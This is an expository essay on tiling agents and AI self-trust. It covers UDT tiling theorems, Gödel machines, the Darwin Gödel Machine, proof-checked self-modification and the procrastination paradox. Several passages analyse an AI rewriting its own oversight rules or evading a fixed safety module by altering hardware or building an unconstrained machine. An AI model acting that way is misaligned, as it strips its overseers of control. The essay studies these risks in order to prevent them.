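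UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open. Theorem 2 shows that it tiles, given Policy Fairness and a further assumption, *Policy Coordination*. Under Policy Coordination, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy looks at least as good to the agent as the response it would actually give. The button game can violate this assumption. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but an agent with q below one third judges each green press to be worse than a red one.

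Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying act after some observation. Its policy would then include that act. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of this policy is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective version's response to the same observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response is not a self-modification, so the agent didn't strictly prefer the self-modifying act, which contradicts the assumption.

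The assumption already contained most of the conclusion. Demski and colleagues themselves called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent ends up trusting its decisions only because it believes they are good. They wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about how it makes decisions.

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Theorem 3 comes closer to that, and an example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose that snow is on the way. Tonight the timetable program can heat the track switches or leave them cold. At dawn, when it will have no record of what it did tonight, it will run either a full service or a reduced one. The payoffs are:

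| | Full service at dawn | Reduced service at dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the switches tonight | $100 | $60 |
| Leave them cold tonight | $20 | $70 |

The program has another option. It could heat the switches and also rewrite its code to force a reduced service at dawn. Theorem 3 shows that some ordinary act is at least as good, given five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
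- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a response is worth exactly as much as going through the same motions without changing anything and then giving that response anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects at least as much from "my later half of the best pair of actions, whatever that is" as it does from the best pair itself. (Argmax is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
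- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the action UDT 1.0 picks later will be the later half of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will tell it to do.

The proof compares the self-modifying act with a series of alternatives, each worth at least as much as the one before:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying act is worth the same as heating the switches given a reduced service at dawn, which is $60.
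2. The best ordinary act tonight, given a reduced service at dawn, is worth at least that much. It is to leave the switches cold, for $70.
3. The best pair of actions is worth at least that much. It is to heat the switches and run a full service, for $100.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the program expects at least that much from its best ordinary act tonight, given that at dawn it will take its half of the best pair, whatever that is.
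5. By Action Coordination, the program can replace "its half of the best pair" with "the action UDT 1.0 picks at dawn".
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the program is already certain that it will take the action UDT 1.0 picks, so it can drop this condition. What is left is the value of its best ordinary act tonight.

The self-modifying act is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act. The same steps work for any other payoffs and any change to a single response, as long as the assumptions hold. The program never had to know that it would run a full service, so this result, unlike Theorem 1, satisfies Vinge's principle.

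Action Coordination is a substantial assumption even here. At dawn, UDT 1.0 evaluates each service using the program's prior beliefs about whether it heated the switches. If the program gives heating a probability of h, a full service is worth 100h + 20(1 − h) dollars and a reduced one is worth 60h + 70(1 − h). The full service is better only if h is above 5/9. A program less confident that it heated the switches would run a reduced service, much as the agent in the button game presses red. It would then have a good reason to heat the switches tonight and rewrite its code to force a full service.

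An earlier proof, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, needed a stronger assumption. The agent had to be certain that what it does in one situation never affects which action is best in another. The railway doesn't meet that condition, because the full service is better when the switches are warm and the reduced service is better when they are cold.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

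Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding of the five assumptions. Suppose that, with the switches heated, a full service is worth $100 and a reduced one $60. The program has these values but hasn't yet worked out which service belongs to the best pair. If it gives each a 50 per cent chance, it may calculate an expected value of only $80 for heating the switches and then running "whichever is best". Forcing a full service looks better, because that is worth $100.

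A reasoner with unlimited time would see its mistake at once, since these figures already imply that the full service is better, but a real reasoner may not have made the connection yet. *Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt*, an earlier attempt at a theorem of this kind, ran into the opposite gap, in which an agent that doesn't know which action its policy will select may expect more from "whatever my policy does" than from any particular action. Theorem 3 allows for this because it only requires the agent not to underestimate its future choice, so an overconfident agent meets the requirement as easily as a well-informed one.

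Demski and colleagues compared the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They conceded that this comes close to violating Vinge's principle. The agent doesn't have to predict its action, but it has to judge the action's value as well as if it had predicted it.

They also acknowledged other weaknesses. The agent can change only one response at a time, which leaves out most of what people mean by self-modification. They expected to relax this restriction a good deal, but perhaps not entirely, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change. The proof also places expectations inside expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The system Christiano and his co-authors described in 2013 could handle these, but no program can compute it. Demski and colleagues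 presented all their results as mathematical sketches that needed further work.

### Agents that have not finished thinking

A more realistic theorem would cover agents with limited computing time. Demski and colleagues proposed building these agents on logical induction and had some conjectures about how to do it.

One difficulty is that UDT relies heavily on the agent's prior. A logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, because the traders have had no time to correct them. An agent that stuck to the commitments it would have made at that stage would behave more or less arbitrarily. It would do better to use what it has worked out since, except when ignoring it has some advantage.

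Demski and colleagues explained this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega now uses a biased coin, with every degree of bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Suppose that ten practice tosses all land heads, which makes the probability of heads on the next toss 11/12. The real toss also lands heads, and Omega asks for $10. Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

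- Omega may consider only what the agent would do after seeing ten heads. A policy of paying then loses $10 with probability 11/12 and gains $100 with probability 1/12, for an average loss of about 83 cents, so the agent should refuse. In general, it should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- Omega may instead consider everything the agent might have seen in practice, and pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the $10. Being willing to pay after ten heads then makes the $100 more likely in all the other cases too. The agent should pay, just as in the original problem.

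So the agent should take account of the practice tosses if Omega's prediction does, and otherwise ignore them. Demski and colleagues wanted an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to.

But it isn't clear what counts as an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. The agent's state of knowledge is its whole list of prices, so UDT would need a probability for every list the agent might come to have. A sentence that states such a list in full is far longer than any the inductor has priced so far.

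In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed a way to assign probabilities to these enormous sentences. Each day's change in prices then becomes an ordinary update on what the new prices are. But Eisenstat's conditions are still too weak, because they allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so to give probability 0 to every change that occurs.

The paper suggests further conditions. One, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes something about every case should also believe it about each particular case, even if the sentence about that case is too long to have been assigned a probability yet. Demski and colleagues conjectured that conditions like these would allow a more realistic tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, though they expected the theorem to remain "woefully unrealistic".

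### Replacing faith with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft from 2026, is an attempt to replace the most demanding assumption with something an agent could learn. It is unsigned and shows no sign of peer review, but the author is probably Eduard Kapelko. The draft is on the website of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics whose list of projects includes a paper on "cyclic ablation", and Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) is about removing deceptive behaviour from a language model.

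The draft begins with a proof that a small lack of faith does little harm. If the agent underestimates "my half of the best pair" by at most ε, no self-modifying act can look better than the best ordinary act by more than ε. The bound holds because the proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, at step 4, and no later step makes the error larger. For example, when the program expected $80 instead of $100, ε was $20, and forcing a full service looked $20 better than leaving the code alone.

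The draft then lets the agent learn. The agent faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly and records what each pair of actions earned. This type of agent, which Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023, tests claims such as "heating the switches and running a full service earns $100" against its record. The draft proves that the difference between the best pair and the pair this agent picks, averaged over all the rounds so far, tends to 0. The draft also allows for errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, which tend to 0 on average too.

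An agent's average error can tend to 0 even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, an agent that made a mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make only a thousand mistakes in the first million rounds. That may be good enough for choosing a timetable, but it is less reassuring when the mistake is an unwise change to the agent's own code, because such a change may be permanent.

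The draft still requires Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness, and it adds other assumptions. The agent's estimates must come to match the rewards it gets, and its probabilities for the relevant comparisons must match how often those comparisons turn out to be true. The main version of the theorem also assumes that the act with the highest true value is never a self-modification, which is close to what one would like to prove. The theorem then shows that the agent's own estimates will come to agree with that assumption on average.

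The main version also assumes that one act is best now whatever the agent does later. The railway example violates this assumption, since heating the switches is better before a full service and worse before a reduced one. So although the draft removes the need for Faith in Joint Argmax, its main theorem excludes a case that Theorem 3 can cover.

The main version also assumes *branch independence*, which means that what the agent does in one situation gives no information about what it does in another. The draft has an example of what can happen without this assumption. Suppose act A earns 0.9 if the agent later does X and 0.2 if it later does Y, while act B earns 0.8 and 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent always follows A with Y and B with X, A earns 0.2 and B earns 0.8.

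The draft offers two ways to do without branch independence. In one, the agent checks directly that its act is best whatever it does in the other situation. The result then covers only the arrangements that pass this check, which may not include the best one.

Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely, and so learn what each pair is worth. The theorem then no longer needs any assumption about how the payoffs are arranged or which act is truly best. The agent doesn't have to try self-modifications either, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn their value by taking the same actions without modifying itself.

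However, the average reward for each pair must never change. The timetable program would also have to run a full service over cold switches occasionally to keep its estimates accurate. That is acceptable if the worst result is a delay, but not if it is a collision.

All versions of the theorem concern an agent that changes a single response and keeps using the same logical inductor. The draft leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, in which case parent and successor may assign different probabilities to the same sentence. This would usually be the situation when a parent builds a better reasoner than itself.

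### From one agent to two

Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records that Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the button game, for instance, a note from the first round saying "I pressed green" would make green the better choice in the second. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts before producing a manuscript, *Communication & Trust*, in September 2025. The 2026 draft mentions it as a possible way to deal with successors that have their own inductors.

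LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* proposes making UDT less rigid. UDT never changes the probabilities it uses to evaluate actions, so in some senses it doesn't learn. An open-minded agent would let some of these probabilities change without updating fully on everything it observes.

More recently, Demski has given less priority to finding a perfect decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, he now wants a model closer to what happens in leading AI companies. The model would have two logical inductors that both update on evidence in the ordinary way, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. Demski wants to know when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because it relates an inductor only to its own later prices.

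## The view that self-improving systems can do without a proof of self-trust

Engineers improve software by testing it, running it through a checker they trust and having people review the changes. None of this involves proving the soundness schema. On this view, the Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that act on proofs in one fixed theory, and the sensible response is to build another kind of agent.

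This view has a lot in its favor. People revise their own habits of thought without running into Löb's theorem, and the theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong made the point about probabilistic agents but, as Demski and colleagues noted, did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves. So the view still needs an account of how a self-improving system can tell a good change from a bad one.

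### The Gödel machine

An early design of this kind does use proofs, but it requires a proof about only one change at a time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the outside world using an ordinary learning method, which need not be very good. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures expected future success. Time spent computing, including on the proof search, counts against utility.

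The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present program

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a very general method that spends a long time on preparations. Its world, however, gives the most reward for pressing a lever repeatedly. A short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. The machine only has to determine which course yields more reward, not how much each yields.

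The searcher tries out programs that write proofs and divides its time among them according to probabilities fixed at the start. Schmidhuber proved that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that any given program would need by itself. The constant can be enormous. If the programming language has ten instructions and all are equally likely, a particular program of twenty instructions gets one step in every 10²⁰. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that program's first step. The machine could later replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after finding a proof that the replacement is useful.

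Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected to the standard a rewrite has to meet. In their example, an asteroid is approaching, and a rewrite that saves 1,000 people and then stops counts as an improvement, even though it is a terrible choice if a little more thought would have saved everyone.

A theorem in Schmidhuber's paper seems to rule this out. "Continuing with the present program" includes continuing to search, so the comparison covers every rewrite the machine might find later. If the machine would soon find a way to save everyone, saving 1,000 now is not better than waiting, and the machine should be unable to prove that it is. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, in the sense that adopting it beats waiting for another.

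The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but it needs a stronger assumption, because consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms wrongly implied that the asteroid would hit before the search could find anything better, the machine would save its 1,000 people and stop, without contradicting itself.

The machine also has difficulty valuing further search, because that value depends on whether the rewrites it finds are good. It will adopt those rewrites because it has proved that they are good. To count their benefits in advance, it must establish that whatever it proves is true, which is the soundness schema again. Otherwise it must work through the whole search beforehand or leave the value of searching undetermined. A rewrite that saves 1,000 people and then stops is much easier to assess, because a stopped program will never act on another proof. The method therefore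 favours simple successors over ones that keep reasoning.

This problem arises even for doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, an improvement Schmidhuber thought might be easy to prove. Finding proofs sooner is better only if acting on them is good. The machine cannot prove that in general, though a person would take it for granted. Schmidhuber saw an advantage in the fact that a proof about one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. I think this is also why such proofs would be so hard to find.

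Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but argued that people can't do much about those either. That seems wrong, since people often adopt improvements they have tried out but never proved.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's self-rewriting but dropped its proofs. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit other programs. It changes the code around the model, such as the agent's editing tools and the steps it follows, while the model itself stays frozen.

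The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, and had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated the following cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
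3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system throws it away.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real open-source software projects. The other was Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tried the best agents with a different language model, or on the test they hadn't evolved on.

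| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The archive mattered because some changes lowered performance at first but led to better agents later. In the lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified, performance dipped twice, at the 4th and 56th cycles. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the changes. The second comparison is some evidence for the design's assumption that an agent better at coding is also better at improving itself.

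SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September, Epoch AI (2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

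I don't think this invalidates the result. The first and last agents used the same language model, so if the model had seen some of the answers, both would have benefited, and the scores on Polyglot rose too. But it is hard to know what a score of 50 per cent means on such a test. A parent that relies on testing has to trust the test, just as one that relies on proof has to trust its axioms, and the coding agents had no way to discover that their test was faulty.

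A parent that picks the best of many successors should expect it to do somewhat worse in use than it did on the test, even if the test is sound. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but the agent that scored 38 per cent got only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Chance probably explains some of the difference, since the top scorer among dozens of agents has usually been a bit lucky.

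Testing a successor may not show how well its own successors will perform, which also matters for the parent's decision. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer to what the parent needs, although nobody can test descendants that don't exist yet.

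### A proof with every change

Testing suits changes that one can undo. A railway can't risk collisions to find out whether a signalling program is safe, so some researchers want each change to come with a proof. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argued that this has become practical. A language model can now propose a change together with a proof, and because a small, trusted program can check the proof, nobody has to trust the language model.

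Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each level controls how the level below it works, and a program can change the rules it runs under. A gate between levels admits a change only with a proof that the new rules are a *conservative extension* of the old ones, meaning that they may add new behaviour, but whatever worked before must still give the same result.

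One change gives meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The gate allows this change because (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It blocks a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would become 6 and no proof of conservative extension exists.

The proof is about a particular piece of code, as it was for the multiplication routine in the register example, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. People outside the system vouch for the proof checker.

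This gate protects the old behaviour whether or not it was any good. A timetable program under such a rule could add trains on a new line, but it could never move a badly timed departure. A designer could use a looser rule, but would then have to state in advance which new results count as better. The system can also change a gate's rule, but only through the gate one level up, so at any moment there is a highest gate that nothing in the system has checked. Amin listed among the open questions the theory of "iterated reflection", the branch of logic that studies sequences of theories such as T, T+1 and T+2.

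### How sure one has to be

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, made a similar argument against MIRI in an online discussion with Benja Fallenstein. He granted that no method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but argued that a system that chooses its own changes can stick to ones that are easy to reason about.

One way to do this is to replace the world with a cruder model. For the railway, we could divide the track into sections and list every section that a train might enter next, including some moves that could never happen. The number of arrangements is then finite, so a computer can check them all. If no reachable arrangement has two trains in the same section, the real trains won't collide. Steinhardt said that techniques like this had been extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems. If they weren't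 enough, the system could require a safety proof with each change. It would miss some safe changes that have no proof, but this didn't seem a great loss to him.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's research had started by requiring a safety proof, and that MIRI had never been worried about missing a few safe changes. Steinhardt presumably trusted a system that requires such proofs because a change with a proof of safety really is safe. The Löbian obstacle keeps the AI from reasoning that way about its own successor.

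Steinhardt answered that he wouldn't use that sort of argument and that a proof should engage with how the program works. Fallenstein thought this was fine for one program but not for a long line of them. An AI far more intelligent than we are will build the millionth one, using design principles that nobody understands today. We can't examine the millionth AI's code now, so we can only argue that each AI in the line builds safe successors because its own builder made sure that it would. The first AI can't foresee the millionth either, so it must be able to make the same argument.

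I think Fallenstein was right about this, provided each system must hand over to the next without anyone checking. If people can inspect each new system before it takes over, they can use Steinhardt's methods on its code, and nobody needs to justify trusting the millionth AI today.

Steinhardt's deeper objection was that the argument was too abstract. The idea that human reasoning would run into Löb's theorem seemed odd to him, and his own experience and what he had seen of his colleagues' work on program analysis suggested otherwise. He wanted concrete examples. Fallenstein could offer simple models of agents that reason by logic, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI, because nobody could specify one.

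Fallenstein also agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but thought it wasn't reliable enough. Suppose someone makes a working copy of Steinhardt's brain in a computer, and the copy tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the copy would end up with different values, stop working, or realise how much confidence each change required and give up on most of them. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get that much confidence.

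For a system to have a 99 per cent chance of making a billion independent changes without a mistake, the chance of a mistake in each change must be about one in 100 billion. Establishing that by simple trials, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

But the calculation assumes that one mistake would ruin everything. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a bad change does little harm because the older agents are still in the archive. A system that can detect and undo its mistakes needs much less confidence in each change. Fallenstein's argument is strongest for mistakes the system can't detect, which may well include a change in values. A successor with slightly different values would judge the change by those values, and might see nothing to correct.

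Steinhardt thought there was probably some kind of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to logic, that was safe enough for the job. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely, and didn't see how AI research would automatically lead to it.

Another participant in the discussion imagined a robot arm in a box, baking cakes next to a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that has a real chance of pressing the button, or for which it can't rule that out. If the robot could also edit its own code, subject to the same veto, the module would presumably allow it to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, since one can prove that both routines put a list in the same order. Most everyday improvements may be like this, and for those the Löbian obstacle is irrelevant. The argument doesn't extend to replacing the planner with one whose plans the module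 can't follow, or to replacing the module itself.

The same participant pointed out that experts in AI and program verification had mostly ignored MIRI's claims, and thought the most likely explanation was that MIRI was mistaken about the claims' importance. I give this a little weight, because those experts were mainly verifying programs that people had written, while MIRI's claims were about programs that write their own successors.

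### Keeping the top level fixed

Perhaps the safety module should never be replaced. In a discussion of Demski's research plans, one reader proposed permanently fixing the top level of the learning algorithm and letting everything beneath it become very powerful. It might then be easier to argue that the system will behave well, because the part that governs all the changes would stay the same.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* already works somewhat like this. Its agents can rewrite their own code, but not the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to let the system modify those rules. They also suggested that a part the system can't modify might evaluate the rest and halt it. However, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 paper, two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify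 themselves.

Demski was doubtful about the reader's proposal. With today's methods, people choose the training procedure but don't know what algorithm it will produce, so they can't rule out that the result contains something like an agent, with its own aims about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would eventually settle into doesn't help much, because any learning system of interest would take too long to get there. The reader replied, correctly, that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would also cover whatever is inside it, but nobody knows how to get such a guarantee.

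Demski also observed that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, people are effectively in a fight with it and must never give it the chance. A capable system might change a fixed top level by altering the hardware it runs on, or get around it by building a second machine without one. People would be much safer if the system would not choose to do either even if it could. Tiling theorems, such as those for UDT, are meant to show this.

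### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies are already using AI to develop AI, although these questions remain unsettled. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

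In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a 2026 survey, also identifies setting the direction of research as the bottleneck that keeps humans involved.

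*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favorable outcome from an independent test, which gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

These figures show that AI can contribute a great deal to building its successors without any theorem about self-trust, which so far supports Steinhardt's view of how the work would go. They don't show that the trust is justified, because they measure only how much of the work people have delegated. That share would be just as high if the successors had a fault that no test had detected. It is also a poor guide to what happens without supervision, because people still decide what to build and whether to use it. According to the survey, the field's most neglected area is rigorous measurement of self-improvement,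 of the sort that regulators could use.

The figures don't refute the 2013 draft either, since Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explicitly said they were not claiming that the Löbian obstacle would stop anyone from building AI. An AI whose designers never solved the problem might work very well and improve itself many times. They worried that nobody, including the AI, would have a good explanation of why the next change was safe.

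## Whether self-trust lets an agent postpone its task for ever

The Löbian obstacle leaves an agent with too little trust in its own reasoning to build a successor. An agent with too much trust can leave its task to a successor, which leaves it to the next one, and so on, so the task is never done. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrated the problem with a button. The agent's only goal is that somebody presses the button on some day, no matter which. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day.

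Suppose the agent waits if it finds a proof that a later version will press the button, and otherwise presses it now. This looks harmless, since waiting costs nothing if the proof is right. On day 0 the agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, a later version has pressed the button.
3. If it waits, its rule guarantees that it has a proof that some version after it will press.
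4. Whatever it proves is true, so some version after it will press.
5. Either way, a later version will press the button.

That is the proof the rule requires, so the agent waits. Tomorrow's version goes through the same five lines and waits too, as does every later version, so no version ever presses the button.

Only line 4 depends on self-trust. If every version uses the same theory and that theory includes its own soundness schema, the failure is expected, because such a theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes.

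An agent that uses ZFC can't prove line 4, so it presses the button on day 0. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. Without that line, the agent can't approve a copy of itself, but it also can't justify putting off its work. Anyone who supplies the line therefore has to make sure the paradox doesn't come back.

### Consistent theories that are false

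Infinite descent supplies line 4 without any theory proving its own soundness. The version on day n uses Tₙ, which proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. This is enough for the argument because the version on day 0 only has to trust the version on day 1. Every version therefore still waits, and T₀ has proved something false.

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong turned this into a theorem, which Yudkowsky wrote up in *The Procrastination Paradox* for a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It states that if an infinite sequence of theories extends Peano arithmetic and each theory proves the soundness of the next, then none of them is true in the standard model, so each proves some false statements about the ordinary natural numbers. Herreshoff's theories wrongly prove that ZF is inconsistent, and the theorem shows that some defect of this kind is unavoidable in any such sequence.

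These theories can still be consistent. For any particular day, T₀ can prove that the version on that day finds its proof and waits. So T₀ proves that nobody presses on day 1, that nobody presses on day 2, and so on, but it also proves that somebody presses on some day. No finite set of these statements is contradictory. Logicians call a theory like this *ω-inconsistent*. In its models, the press happens on a "day" whose number is larger than every ordinary number.

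A paradox devised by the philosopher Stephen Yablo has a similar structure. Imagine an endless queue in which each person says, "Everyone behind me is saying something untrue." If one of them is right, everyone behind that person is wrong. But then the next person is both wrong and right, because everyone further back is wrong too. So nobody can be right, but that makes what they all say true. Nobody in the queue talks about themselves, just as no version of the agent relies on its own proofs. According to *Yablo's Paradox and ω-inconsistency* (2005), a natural formal version of Yablo's list is consistent but ω-inconsistent, like Herreshoff's theories.

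According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Yablo concluded that Tarski's hierarchy, in which a richer language describes the truth of a poorer one, prevents paradox only if it has a bottom level. The article also quotes Saul Kripke, who noticed in 1975 that one can build an endless descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, but didn't know whether it could cause trouble. Herreshoff's series is much like that chain, with soundness schemas instead of truth predicates, and the button example shows one kind of trouble the series can cause.

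An infinite chain of support doesn't always produce falsehoods, though. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) spreads the sentence "I am provable" over an infinite sequence of sentences and uses Löb's theorem to show that they are provable. Those sentences claim only that proofs exist, and the proofs do exist. The agent's proofs, however, are about a button, and proving that somebody will press it doesn't cause anyone to do so.

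### Which agents press the button

If every theory in the sequence is sound, some version of the agent presses the button. The agent waits on day 0 only if it has proved that a later version will press it, and a sound theory proves only true statements. This gives a simple way to test the designs.

| What the agent relies on | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One theory with its own soundness schema | Everybody waits | The theory vouches for all its own proofs |
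| ZFC alone | Presses on day 0 | It can't rely on its successor's proof |
| A ladder of seven steps above ZFC | Presses on day 7 | The ladder runs out |
| Infinite descent | Everybody waits | Each theory vouches for everything the next one proves |
| Fallenstein's sound series | Somebody presses | Each theory vouches for only some of the next one's proofs |
| Parametric polymorphism | Presses on day 0 | The deadline might be today |
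| Assertibility, with a fixed number of layers | Somebody presses | The system never proves a false claim about the button assertible |
| The probabilities of 2013 | Everybody waits | Each version is certain that a later one will press |
| A reflective oracle | Everybody may wait | The oracle can be certain of a press that never comes |

The ladder prevents endless postponement because it has a last step. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compared the agent's argument to an induction without a base case. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in some kind of countdown, the chain has to end, and one of the agents presses the button.

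Fallenstein's series of sound theories never ends, but each theory proves the next one correct only for claims that a single counterexample would refute. Nothing that happens on a single day could refute "somebody will press the button", so line 4 fails. Little mathematical strength is lost. Logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories in the series are equally strong by that measure.

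Parametric polymorphism uses an unknown deadline instead. On day t, the agent may wait only if it can prove that somebody will press the button by day t + κ. Since κ might be 0, the deadline might be today, so the agent can't prove that waiting is safe and presses the button at once. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never discovers anything about κ, so every later version is in the same position as the first.

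This makes the agent too hasty. If track repairs take three days, the agent can't prove that starting them today will finish them by day t + κ, because κ might be 0, 1 or 2. Its rule then permits neither waiting nor starting.

Weaver didn't discuss the button, but his soundness result rules out every agent waiting. If they all waited, his system would have proved a false statement assertible, namely that some agent presses the button. A rule with a fixed number of layers still can't support an endless line of successors.

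### Certainty without a press

Using probabilities instead of proof doesn't remove the problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions Fallenstein's brief technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. Fallenstein and Soares cited the report for the result that the 2013 system of Christiano and his co-authors is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

To see how this can happen, suppose each version presses the button unless it is certain that a later version will. Let pₙ be the probability the system assigns to a press after day n.

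1. Suppose that pₙ is less than 1 for some n.
2. Then pₙ₊₁ is also less than 1, because any press after day n + 1 is a press after day n.
3. By the system's knowledge of its own probabilities, it is certain that pₙ₊₁ is less than 1.
4. So it is certain that the version on day n + 1 will press.
5. That would be a press after day n, so pₙ is 1, which contradicts line 1.

So pₙ is 1 for every n, and every version is certain that a later one will press, but none does. They would also all wait if each required a probability of only 98 per cent, because the same steps show that the probability never falls below that.

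*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar argument for agents that consult a reflective oracle. For every version of the agent, the oracle must assign probability 1 to "this version or a later one presses", but it may also assign probability 0 to that version's pressing. An agent that is certain of a later press may either press or wait, so the oracle permits endless waiting but does not require it. The oracle's answer about each version relies on its answer about the next, and no actual press is needed to support any of these answers.

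Ordinary doubt would help if it came from outside this reasoning. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine will break down tonight, waiting gives at most a 99 per cent chance of a press. An agent that picks the better option therefore presses now, unless waiting has some other benefit.

### Goals without a deadline

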